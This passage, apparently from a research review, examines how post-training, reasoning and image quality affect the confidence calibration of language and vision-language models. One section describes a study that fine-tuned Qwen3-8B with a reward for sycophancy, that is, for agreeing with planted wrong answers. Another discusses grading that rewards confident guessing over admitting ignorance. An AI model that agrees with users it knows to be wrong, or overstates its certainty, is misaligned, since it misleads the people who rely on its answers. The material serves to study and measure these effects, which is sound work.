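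A released instruction-tuned model has usually been through several stages of training, so comparing it with its base version doesn't show which stage harmed calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore also tested three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the rejected one. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with the theory, which can extend to training on example responses but not to DPO. However, the comparison covers only one lineage at one model size.

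Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as an early record of the same loss of calibration after training on human feedback. They also suggest that the chat format contributes to this loss. In experiments they cite, instruction-tuned models assigned more confidence to an answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own output than when the user supplied it. Comparing a base model reading plain text with a tuned model reading a chat therefore changes both the training and the prompt format.

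Even the wording of a question can change the measured uncertainty. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, kept the model and the number of samples fixed, and drew the samples either from one wording of a question or from several paraphrases. Using paraphrases improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones without lowering accuracy. (Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measure it with AUROC.)

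### Preference rewards and sycophancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's judgements scores each response, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the language model to score higher. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, compared models before and after this step. They also tested a reward based on the model's own confidence. For each question, the model wrote ten answers with different first tokens. They ranked these by the average gap between the two most probable tokens within the answer, then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked answers, using either PPO or DPO. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets, on GSM8K and MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems:

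| Model and test | Before | RLHF | Own confidence, PPO | Own confidence, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 0.208 (79%) | 0.232 (74%) | 0.184 (78%) | 0.251 (72%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.429 (54%) | 0.512 (47%) | 0.419 (59%) | 0.382 (51%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 0.074 (98%) | 0.127 (98%) | 0.078 (99%) | 0.105 (96%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 0.122 (86%) | 0.178 (82%) | 0.125 (88%) | 0.174 (85%) |

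RLHF raised ECE in all four cases, but not always through overconfidence. Gemma was wrong on only about 2% of the MultiArith problems after RLHF, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.02 of its ECE of 0.127, and the rest must be underconfidence. For Qwen on GSM8K, accuracy fell by seven points and ECE rose by eight, so most of the increase could come from the extra mistakes. Both models had already been post-trained before the experiment, so they are poor substitutes for base models.

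The same limit helps explain why a reward for confidence could improve calibration. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Gemma was 97% accurate with an ECE of 0.161, so it was mostly underconfident. PPO with the confidence reward lowered the ECE to 0.051, though the DPO version raised it to 0.188. On GSM8K, Qwen's ECE after PPO was almost equal to its 41% error rate, as it would be if the model were nearly certain of every answer. van Niekerk and colleagues say their method restores calibration, but these figures support that only where the model started out underconfident.

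In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with a reward for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Training prompts contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for confident wording. Sahoo trained a control version on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

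Calibration barely changed, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 exam questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic version, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak to test whether sycophancy affects calibration. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the training loss suggests that it continued to reject planted answers during training.

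Sahoo then fitted matrix scaling to each model on 200 of the questions. ECE on the other 800 fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic version and 0.037 for the control. Sahoo interprets the difference as lasting damage from the reward, but the original model had an ECE of 0.060 after the same correction, worse than either.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and code. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a problem and computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If right responses get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and six of eight are right, the average is 0.75, so each right response has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation.)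 The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. All right responses in a group get the same advantage, whether the model gave them a low probability or one close to 1.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five sets of maths problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and calibration improved as measured by the ECE of token probability, which fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749, because wrong answers gained confidence along with right ones.

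Ma and colleagues base their claim of growing overconfidence on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. As defined, this measure cannot exceed ECE, but the reported ECE is only 0.248, so the two figures cannot both be right. The rise in average confidence and the fall in AUROC are better evidence that something went wrong.

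A maths problem has a fixed answer, so a model can justifiably be certain of it. According to Ma and colleagues, the model becomes overconfident because a small change in a question leaves its probabilities almost unchanged but may change the right answer, so it can be just as certain when it is wrong. Without a term to keep entropy up, a model can earn the highest possible reward while dividing its probability among several right responses. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that it must put all its probability on one response to earn that reward.

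Ma and colleagues also prove that, for an overconfident model, the update that best raises accuracy conflicts with the one that best lowers calibration error. Confidence is usually higher in right responses than in wrong ones, so making right responses more probable also raises average confidence. But their calculation of the change in calibration error holds accuracy fixed. If each response keeps the same confidence score between 0 and 1, the accuracy update raises accuracy at least as much as average confidence, so overconfidence does not grow. It would grow only if the scores themselves rose as the model became more certain, which the proof does not cover.

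Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, explain instead why the model becomes worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones. They show that the GRPO update is equivalent to increasing the right response's lead over the wrong one in average log probability per token, summed over all pairs of right and wrong responses. This sum can grow while the ranking gets worse. Suppose the right response leads by 0.1 in each of two pairs, for a sum of 0.2. If one lead grows to 0.6 and the other becomes a deficit of 0.1, the sum rises to 0.5, but the right response now ranks higher in only one pair.

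This shows that GRPO does not guarantee a better ranking. It doesn't prove that the ranking must get worse, although Wang and colleagues call the misalignment inevitable. The ranking did get worse in their experiments, where AUROC fell steadily as accuracy rose during training of the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. They had also removed the KL penalty because earlier work found that it hurt training, so nothing in the objective kept the models near their starting probabilities.

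### Training methods that repair confidence

Some methods add a calibration target to the reward. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) has the model state its confidence and adds a Brier score for that number. CCGSPG changes the GRPO objective according to the model's token probabilities. Ma and colleagues compared both with their own method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), on the same Qwen3-8B model and the same five sets of maths problems:

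| Training | Confidence score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| CCGSPG | Token probability | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

CCGSPG lost about three points of accuracy and gained slightly in calibration. RLCR was nearly four points less accurate than the best GRPO result, but only one point less accurate than GRPO when both models had to state their confidence. RLCR's accuracy loss was larger on some individual tests, such as AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%.

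In DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence value. DCPO avoids the loss by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. When Ma and colleagues removed this separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

DCPO's target for the confidence value is a mix of whether the response was right and how many of the sampled responses were right. The reward falls with the absolute distance from that target, which is not a proper loss. If 60% of the responses are right, the model can't tell which, and the mix has equal weights, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. The confidence that earns the most reward is then 0.8, although the calibrated value is 0.6. The proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper loss, so it doesn't apply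 to the reward actually used, although the measured improvement is still large.

Wang and colleagues' calibration-aware policy optimisation (CAPO) works on token probabilities. It gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong response has the higher probability. With their settings for the larger model, a pair misranked by 0.5 nats per token gets a weight of 0.73, and a pair correctly ranked by the same margin gets 0.27. CAPO also ignores right responses to which the original model gave very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which that model gave very high probability, since these may contain only a small error.

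On AIME 2025, the larger model's AUROC was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO, and the smaller model's was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. SimKO, another fix, lost about 12 points of accuracy on one competition test. CAPO needed its filter for stable training, but adding the filter alone to GRPO did not improve AUROC. The tests measure only how well perplexity ranks responses, not whether the probabilities match accuracy.

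These repairs suggest that the training objective causes much of the damage. CAPO keeps the basic GRPO procedure but changes how it weights and filters responses. It preserves both accuracy and ranking, so better reasoning does not have to make ranking worse. DCPO shows that a model can learn to report a much better calibrated confidence score when training rewards it for doing so. It probably does not repair the probabilities of the answer tokens, because those tokens are still rewarded only for correctness. Ma and colleagues report no calibration figures for these probabilities.

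Ma and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict correctness from token statistics after GRPO. It had an AUROC of only 0.575, and they conclude that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representation. The experiment can't support this conclusion because the classifier did not use hidden states.

### Confidence in reasoning traces

Reasoning can make a model miscalibrated without any change in training. The base models tested by Nakkiran and colleagues were systematically underconfident when they reasoned through maths problems. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but often had only a weak lead. If 30 samples give the right answer and the other 20 contain various errors, semantic confidence is 0.6, but the accuracy of such majority answers may be close to 100%. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K when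 they reasoned, but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

According to the theory, this happens because the model has difficulty predicting its own answer before it has reasoned. Nakkiran and colleagues' adapter test supports the link. Across five base Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, calibration error on GSM8K was lower for models whose answers the adapter predicted more accurately.

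Most tokens in a reasoning trace are easy to predict, which is a further problem for confidence scores computed from them. Zhao (2026, *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 300 GSM8K problems and computed a confidence score for each from the average log probability of the first reasoning step. All 300 scores fell between 0.802 and 0.818, although only 63% of the answers were right.

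This narrow range comes mostly from the formula, as Zhao points out. It adds 1.5 to the average log probability and applies an S-shaped function:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(average log probability + 1.5)))

An average log probability can't be above zero, so the score can't exceed 0.818. Without the added 1.5, the same data give scores from 0.475 to 0.500, and ECE falls from 0.186 to 0.133. The ranking of the problems doesn't change, so its correlation with correctness remains weak, at 0.17. The example shows that an arbitrary formula can determine whether a score looks overconfident or underconfident, but not that token probabilities are useless.

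ECE rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. Average confidence hardly changed, so the increase came from lower accuracy. Only longer solutions reach an eighth step, and these are probably for harder problems, so the confidence score may not have become less reliable within a given solution.

Zhao found a better signal of correctness in how the model's uncertainty about its final answer changes during reasoning. After each step, the model completed the solution five times, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers. Solutions in which this entropy never rose were right 69% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. The corresponding accuracies were 93% and 82% on the full set of 1,319 problems, and 64% and 30% on a harder set.

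In some reasoning models, plain token entropy also separates right answers from wrong ones. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, averaged it over the first stretch of reasoning:

| Model and test | Right answers (bits) | Wrong answers (bits) | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, AIME 2024 | 0.244 | 0.447 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME 2024 | 0.468 | 0.706 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.72 |
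| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.55 |

The last column shows AUROC values calculated from the published effect sizes, assuming that the entropies follow normal distributions with equal variance. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 is much smaller, and Qwen3 got only nine of its problems wrong, so Qwen3's high AUROC on AIME 2024 is uncertain.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the separation to advanced reinforcement learning, which they say Llama 3.3 lacked. The comparison can't establish this, because the models come from different developers and differ in much more than that stage of training. It also shows discrimination rather than calibration, the word they use. A typical right answer from GPT-OSS 120B had higher entropy than a typical wrong answer from Qwen3, so each model needs its own threshold.

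These results are compatible with the damage from GRPO. AUROC fell in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but at 0.749 it was still well above chance. The tests also use different comparisons. Sharma and Chopra compare answers across problems, so entropy can do well by separating easy problems from hard ones. Wang and colleagues compare right and wrong responses to the same problem, which is harder, and GRPO's AUROC fell as low as 0.54 in that test. A token score may therefore help in choosing which problems need a human check but help little in choosing among several solutions to one problem.

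Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had no access to token probabilities in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, so they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini to state their confidence. The models often stated confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. Asking the models to review the reasoning critically before estimating their confidence again improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025.

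### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common grading rules encourage the same behaviour. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise the argument, most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so never abstaining maximises a model's expected score. Developers who select or train models by such scores will therefore favour confident guessing.

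The rewards in GRPO have the same property. Suppose that one of eight responses is a correct guess, six are wrong guesses and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so the correct guess has an advantage of 0.875. "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.125, the same as the wrong guesses. Repeated updates would make "I don't know" less probable even on questions where the model is nearly always wrong.

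Kalai and colleagues propose grading that penalizes confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. A one-point penalty for wrong answers, as in Plaut and colleagues' test, makes abstaining the better choice when a model's chance of being right is below 50%, but it would not calibrate the probabilities of the answers the model does give. In the opening example, A would earn 0.2 points on average, B would lose 0.2 and abstaining would earn nothing, so the best policy would still be to answer A with a probability of 1. Making 0.6 the best value would require a proper loss on the confidence itself, as in RLCR.

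## Calibration measured in vision-language models

A vision-language model can misinterpret the image before it processes the question, a source of error that text-only models don't have. How well its output probabilities reflect such errors depends on its design. Contrastive models such as CLIP choose among captions the user supplies, while generative models produce an answer token by token.

### How CLIP's confidence depends on the captions

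For each caption k, CLIP takes the cosine similarity sₖ between the caption's vector and the image's, divides it by a temperature τ that it learned during pretraining, and applies a softmax over the captions:

pₖ = exp(sₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Suppose τ is 0.01 and a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.28 to "a photo of a cat". Dividing by τ gives logits of 30 and 28, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.88. If the user adds 98 unrelated captions with a similarity of 0.24 each, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.73. If the user instead adds "a photo of a puppy", also at 0.30, it drops to 0.47. The image and its similarity to "dog" are the same in all three cases.

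The score estimates how likely a caption is to be right, assuming that exactly one caption in the list is right. If a photograph of a wolf had the same two similarities, "dog" would also get 0.88, although neither caption fits.

Pretraining gives only limited reason to expect vision-language models to be calibrated. CLIP learns by cross-entropy, a proper loss, but its task is to pick out an image's caption from others in the same training batch, most of which describe something quite different. Choosing among a hundred species of flower is much harder, and the theory does not imply that a temperature suited to one task will suit the other.

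### Zero-shot, fine-tuned and prompt-tuned CLIP

People often use CLIP zero-shot, meaning on classes it was not specifically trained for, and its raw confidence is then somewhat too high. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) fitted a second temperature on top of the learned one and found best values of about 1.55 for one CLIP model and 1.35 for another. At 1.55, the confidence of 0.88 in the example becomes 0.78. Each model's best value was nearly the same across prompts and datasets. A single temperature per model lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every setting, but a temperature fitted to labelled examples of the task itself did significantly better.

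For CLIP, this correction also seems to work on images unlike those used to fit it. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) fitted temperatures on half of the validation images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The same temperatures lowered CLIP's calibration error on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older classifier got them wrong. Other models showed no such clear improvement. Unlike CLIP's, BERT's fitted temperature did not help on HellaSWAG.

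After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were also better calibrated than other models, including CLIP models fine-tuned for the task. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) repeats this finding and adds that more accurate models were generally better calibrated. Both papers measure calibration here by cross-entropy, which falls as accuracy rises even if calibration stays the same, so part of the link between accuracy and calibration comes from the metric itself. The earlier paper compares models of similar accuracy, which makes its result for zero-shot CLIP more convincing.

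Prompt tuning adapts CLIP with less computation than retraining it. The developer keeps the network's weights fixed and replaces the standard words around the class name ("a photo of a") with vectors trained on labelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls the classes in those images base classes and the remaining classes in the same task new classes. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) compared seven tuning methods on eleven datasets and found that tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones.

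*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes both errors to the margin between the largest and second-largest logits. Tuning makes this margin too small on base classes and too large on new ones. To correct this, the paper adds two terms to the training loss, one that regulates the margins and one that keeps the distribution of caption vectors close to what it was before tuning.

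A single temperature can't correct both underconfidence, which needs a value below 1, and overconfidence, which needs a value above 1. Suppose a tuned model has a confidence of 0.80 on two-way choices, but is right 90% of the time on base classes and 70% on new ones. A developer who has labels only for base classes would choose a temperature of 0.63, which raises the confidence to 0.90. This removes the error on base classes but doubles it on new ones, from 0.10 to 0.20.

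The errors can still be small in absolute terms. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* reports ECE values between 0.007 and 0.048 on ImageNet for the zero-shot, tuned and several corrected versions of one CLIP model. The chat models that Dhar and colleagues tested had average errors of 0.10 to 0.26 before correction. The CLIP results concern the scale of the confidence scores and do not show how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

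### Token probability and weak visual evidence

A generative model's token probabilities depend on both the image and the text, but they don't show how much each contributed. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a fire engine, and the wording alone makes "red" 19 times as likely as "yellow". A clear photograph of a yellow fire engine should count as evidence of 100 to 1 for "yellow". Combining the two correctly gives "yellow" a probability of 0.84. A model that underuses the image, treating it as evidence of only 10 to 1, gives "red" a probability of 0.66.

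Questions about images often allow this kind of guessing. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, note that about 89% of the answers in VQAv2, a standard dataset, are a single token. Always answering "yes" gets 29.7% of them right without any image.

Short answers remove some of the problems of free text. Chen and colleagues tested three models on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and used the product of the token probabilities as the confidence in an answer. They examined 177 questions that Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered correctly with greedy decoding and incorrectly with sampling. Only 2.5% of the sampled answers meant the same as the right one. The rest were real mistakes, most often numbers that were far off, so competition between different wordings of the same answer had little effect.

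Two Qwen2.5-VL models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were well calibrated on their most probable answer and less so on lower-ranked ones. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older model, was worse calibrated on its top answer. Accuracy could account for much of that difference. The Qwen models answered 82% to 83% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding, so their ECE would have been at most about 0.18 even if they had been certain of every answer. LLaVA got only 24% right, so the same certainty would have given it an ECE of about 0.76.

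For a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, computed P(True), an output-probability score, on visual reasoning benchmarks and found an average ECE of 0.388 and an AUROC of 0.569. The model's accuracy was 65.2%, so overconfidence alone could produce an average ECE of at most 0.348. The model must therefore have been underconfident on some questions. The AUROC is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and no rescaling of the scores would fix that.

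### Reasoning before answering

In the fire-engine example, the answer token follows directly after the question. Many vision-language models now reason in text first, and this changes what the answer's probability measures. If x is the image and question, r a reasoning trace and a the answer, then

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

An ordinary token score uses only the last factor, the probability of the answer given the one trace the model wrote. Suppose six in ten traces end with the answer that an object is 3 inches long, the other four end with 2 inches, and the model assigns 99% probability to each answer given its trace. The score is then 0.99 whichever trace the model writes, although the probability of "3 inches" over all traces is about 0.6.

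Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect on ranking. They compared models with and without a prompt to reason, using the prediction rejection ratio, on which 0 is random rejection and 1 a perfect ranking. The agreement score is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Test | Accuracy, without and with reasoning | Sequence probability, without and with | Agreement, without and with |
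|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3%, 76.2% | 0.710, 0.231 | 0.525, 0.264 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9%, 52.1% | 0.525, 0.241 | 0.436, 0.478 |
| Expert exam questions (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1%, 46.0% | 0.450, 0.123 | 0.107, 0.434 |
| Visual maths (MathVista) | 63.6%, 70.4% | 0.432, 0.219 | 0.345, 0.684 |

Without reasoning, sequence probability was the better score on every test. Reasoning cut its score by about half or more on every test, even where accuracy rose. Perplexity and token entropy also got worse. A version of the model trained to reason lost even more on most tests. On MathVista, its sequence probability scored 0.011, no better than rejecting answers at random. The score for agreement rose on three tests but fell by half on pet breeds, so Welch and colleagues overstate the result when they call agreement reliable throughout.

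To test this explanation, they took 3,900 OK-VQA cases where the predicted answer appeared in the reasoning, replaced every mention of it with a placeholder, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio for sequence probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Replacing the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the lost ranking ability therefore came from the model having already written its answer in the reasoning. Length was not the cause, since longer traces went with lower confidence.

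Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through school maths problems, but they used a different score, so the two results need not conflict. Their semantic confidence score counts answers over many sampled traces, as the agreement score does, so it estimates the whole sum in the formula.

### Dark, blurred and compressed photographs

Degrading an image directly tests whether a model's confidence depends on the visual evidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, to name the dish in 100 food photographs, with four options each. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of image damage at three strengths, and measured confidence as the plain average of the answer tokens' probabilities.

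| Photographs | Qwen2-VL accuracy | Qwen2-VL AUROC | SmolVLM accuracy | SmolVLM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Strongest compression | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Strongest motion blur | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Strongest glare | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

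Outside severe low light, Qwen2-VL's token probability had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99 in every condition where the model made at least one error. The model's stated confidence was nearly constant, and its AUROC was usually close to chance. Some of the highest AUROCs are weak evidence because they depend on a single error. In six of the nineteen conditions, accuracy was 0.99 on about 100 photographs, which means one wrong answer, and the AUROC is then just the share of right answers that scored above it. The results for strong glare, blur and moderate low light are better evidence because each includes 7 to 13 errors.

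The severe low-light condition reduced image brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, while its average token probability fell by only 0.057. Its ECE reached 0.606, compared with roughly 0.02 to 0.12 in most other conditions. SmolVLM's average token probability was 0.84 while its accuracy was 0.42, so its ECE must have been at least 0.42.

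Ferdous also tried temperature scaling on Qwen2-VL's stated confidence, not its token probability. A temperature of 0.50, fitted on undamaged photographs, lowered ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. On undamaged photographs the model typically stated 0.90 and was right 99% of the time, so the fit raised 0.90 to 0.99. In severe low light the same temperature raised 0.87 to 0.98, further from the accuracy of 0.22. A higher temperature would have helped, but with only two outcomes no temperature can move 0.87 below 0.5. A correction fitted on good images can therefore worsen calibration on bad ones. Token probability might fail in the same way, but Ferdous did not test that.

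The study has one author, uses one dataset and simulates camera faults in software. The size of the collapse is also uncertain. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.60 for the same Qwen2-VL model at the same precision in severe low light, compared with 0.22 in the first study. The second study also accepted replies that gave only the name of a dish instead of following the requested format. If the model dropped the format more often in low light, the first study may have marked some right answers wrong. With an accuracy of 0.60 and the same token probabilities, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.23 instead of 0.61, which is still large. SmolVLM's accuracy also collapsed, even though its prompt asked only for the answer.

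### Model size and quantization

The second study asks which model to run when memory is limited. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, here 4 instead of 16, so a larger model fits in the same space. Averaged over the same nineteen conditions, the results were:

| Qwen2-VL version | Accuracy | Token probability AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 0.904 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
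| 2B, 4-bit | 0.888 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 0.935 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Quantizing the small model lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points but reduced its ability to rank answers much more. Part of that reduction may come from the format of the replies. The 16-bit model gave a readable confidence value 99% of the time, but the 4-bit model did so only 64% of the time, often because it replied with just the name of the dish. For those replies, Ferdous averaged the probabilities over the whole reply instead of the answer portion, so the 4-bit model's scores mix two kinds of measurement. There was no 16-bit version of the 7B model, so the effect of quantizing a larger model is unknown.

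ECE was between 0.01 and 0.07 for every version and both scores, so it did not show most of these differences. The 16-bit model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 for its token probability, because the model stated about 0.9 nearly every time and was right about 90% of the time. But its stated confidence ranked answers barely better than guessing. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested stated confidence on a different visual task, found a rank correlation of −0.96 between ECE and accuracy and therefore preferred calibration plots.

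A practical system has to fix its threshold in advance. Ferdous set each model's threshold so that it would answer 90% of the undamaged photographs, then kept that threshold for the damaged ones. Under strong glare, the 4-bit 2B model still answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those wrong, while the 7B model answered 44% and got none wrong. In severe low light, the 7B model answered 39%, again without an error, although its accuracy over all the photographs was 0.80. The darkness evidently lowered its token probability. However, no errors in about 39 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%. Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality for such conditions.

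### Misleading images and visual ambiguity

Naming a dish from four options is an easy test. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, tested five models on open questions and found much weaker results for token scores. On A-OKVQA, which requires everyday knowledge as well as the image, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.63. Two of their datasets set the image against what a model would expect. In VILP, the question suggests one answer and the image shows another. VLMs Are Biased uses misleading pictures that tempt a model to answer from memory. Some of the AUROC values were:

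| Dataset and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA, Gemma 3 | 0.530 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP, Gemma 3 | 0.528 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.537 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma 3 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Token entropy was almost useless on VILP, as expected if the question's wording made the wrong answer probable. Sampling more answers did not help Qwen2.5-VL much either. Ta and colleagues suggest that the model's interpretation of the image is sometimes fixed before it generates any text, so every sample repeats it. To check this, they took wrong answers on the harder VILP images and passed the final hidden states of the image patches through the unembedding matrix to get a distribution over words for each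 patch. When these distributions had low entropy, semantic entropy was also low, even though the answers were wrong.

Their method, visual semantic entropy, adds slight random noise to the image ten times and samples one answer for each copy. It groups the answers by meaning and picks a typical answer for each group. The uncertainty is the average distance in meaning between two of these typical answers, drawn in proportion to group size:

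u = Σ wₖ wₗ d(pₖ, pₗ), over all pairs of different groups k and l

Here wₖ is the share of answers in group k, pₖ is that group's typical answer, and d is the distance in meaning. Most of the improvement comes from the noise. Adding it to ordinary semantic entropy raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA from 0.702 to 0.761.

Ta and colleagues' claim that the method detects ambiguity in the image is less certain. AUROC was 0.791 when they added noise only to objects mentioned in the question or answer, and still 0.752 when they added it everywhere else. The same grouping method without noise reached 0.711, so more than half of the gain from full-image noise remains when the relevant objects are untouched. Some of the signal may reflect how easily any small disturbance changes the answer, which still helps to find errors but doesn't locate them in the image.

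### Separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer to a visual maths problem may come from misreading the diagram or from faulty reasoning about a diagram the model read correctly. VL-Calibration trains a model to state a confidence for each. The model describes the image and states a visual confidence v, then reasons and states a reasoning confidence r. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean,

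c = 2vr / (v + r)

which stays close to the lower of the two. If v is 0.9 and r is 0.3, c is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

The reward combines correctness with a Brier score for c, as in the RLCR method for text models, and adds a target for v. No labels exist for whether a model has seen an image correctly, so Xiao, Xu and Gan estimate this from output probabilities. They hide 80% of the image and measure the KL divergence between the model's token distributions with the full and the masked image. A large divergence means that the description depends on the picture. They then compare it with the average token entropy H of the description:

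visual certainty = log(KL divergence) − log(H)

The target for v is high when the description depends on the image and the token distributions are sharp.

On Qwen3-VL-4B, the method lowered the average ECE of stated confidence over thirteen benchmarks from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. RLCR, which uses a single confidence, achieved most of the drop in ECE, reaching 0.167. Having the model state two confidences without a separate target for the visual confidence v gave 0.164. Adding that target lowered ECE to 0.121, and penalising uncertain visual tokens more heavily in wrong responses lowered it to 0.098. Training also raised accuracy from 51.6% to 72.7%, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

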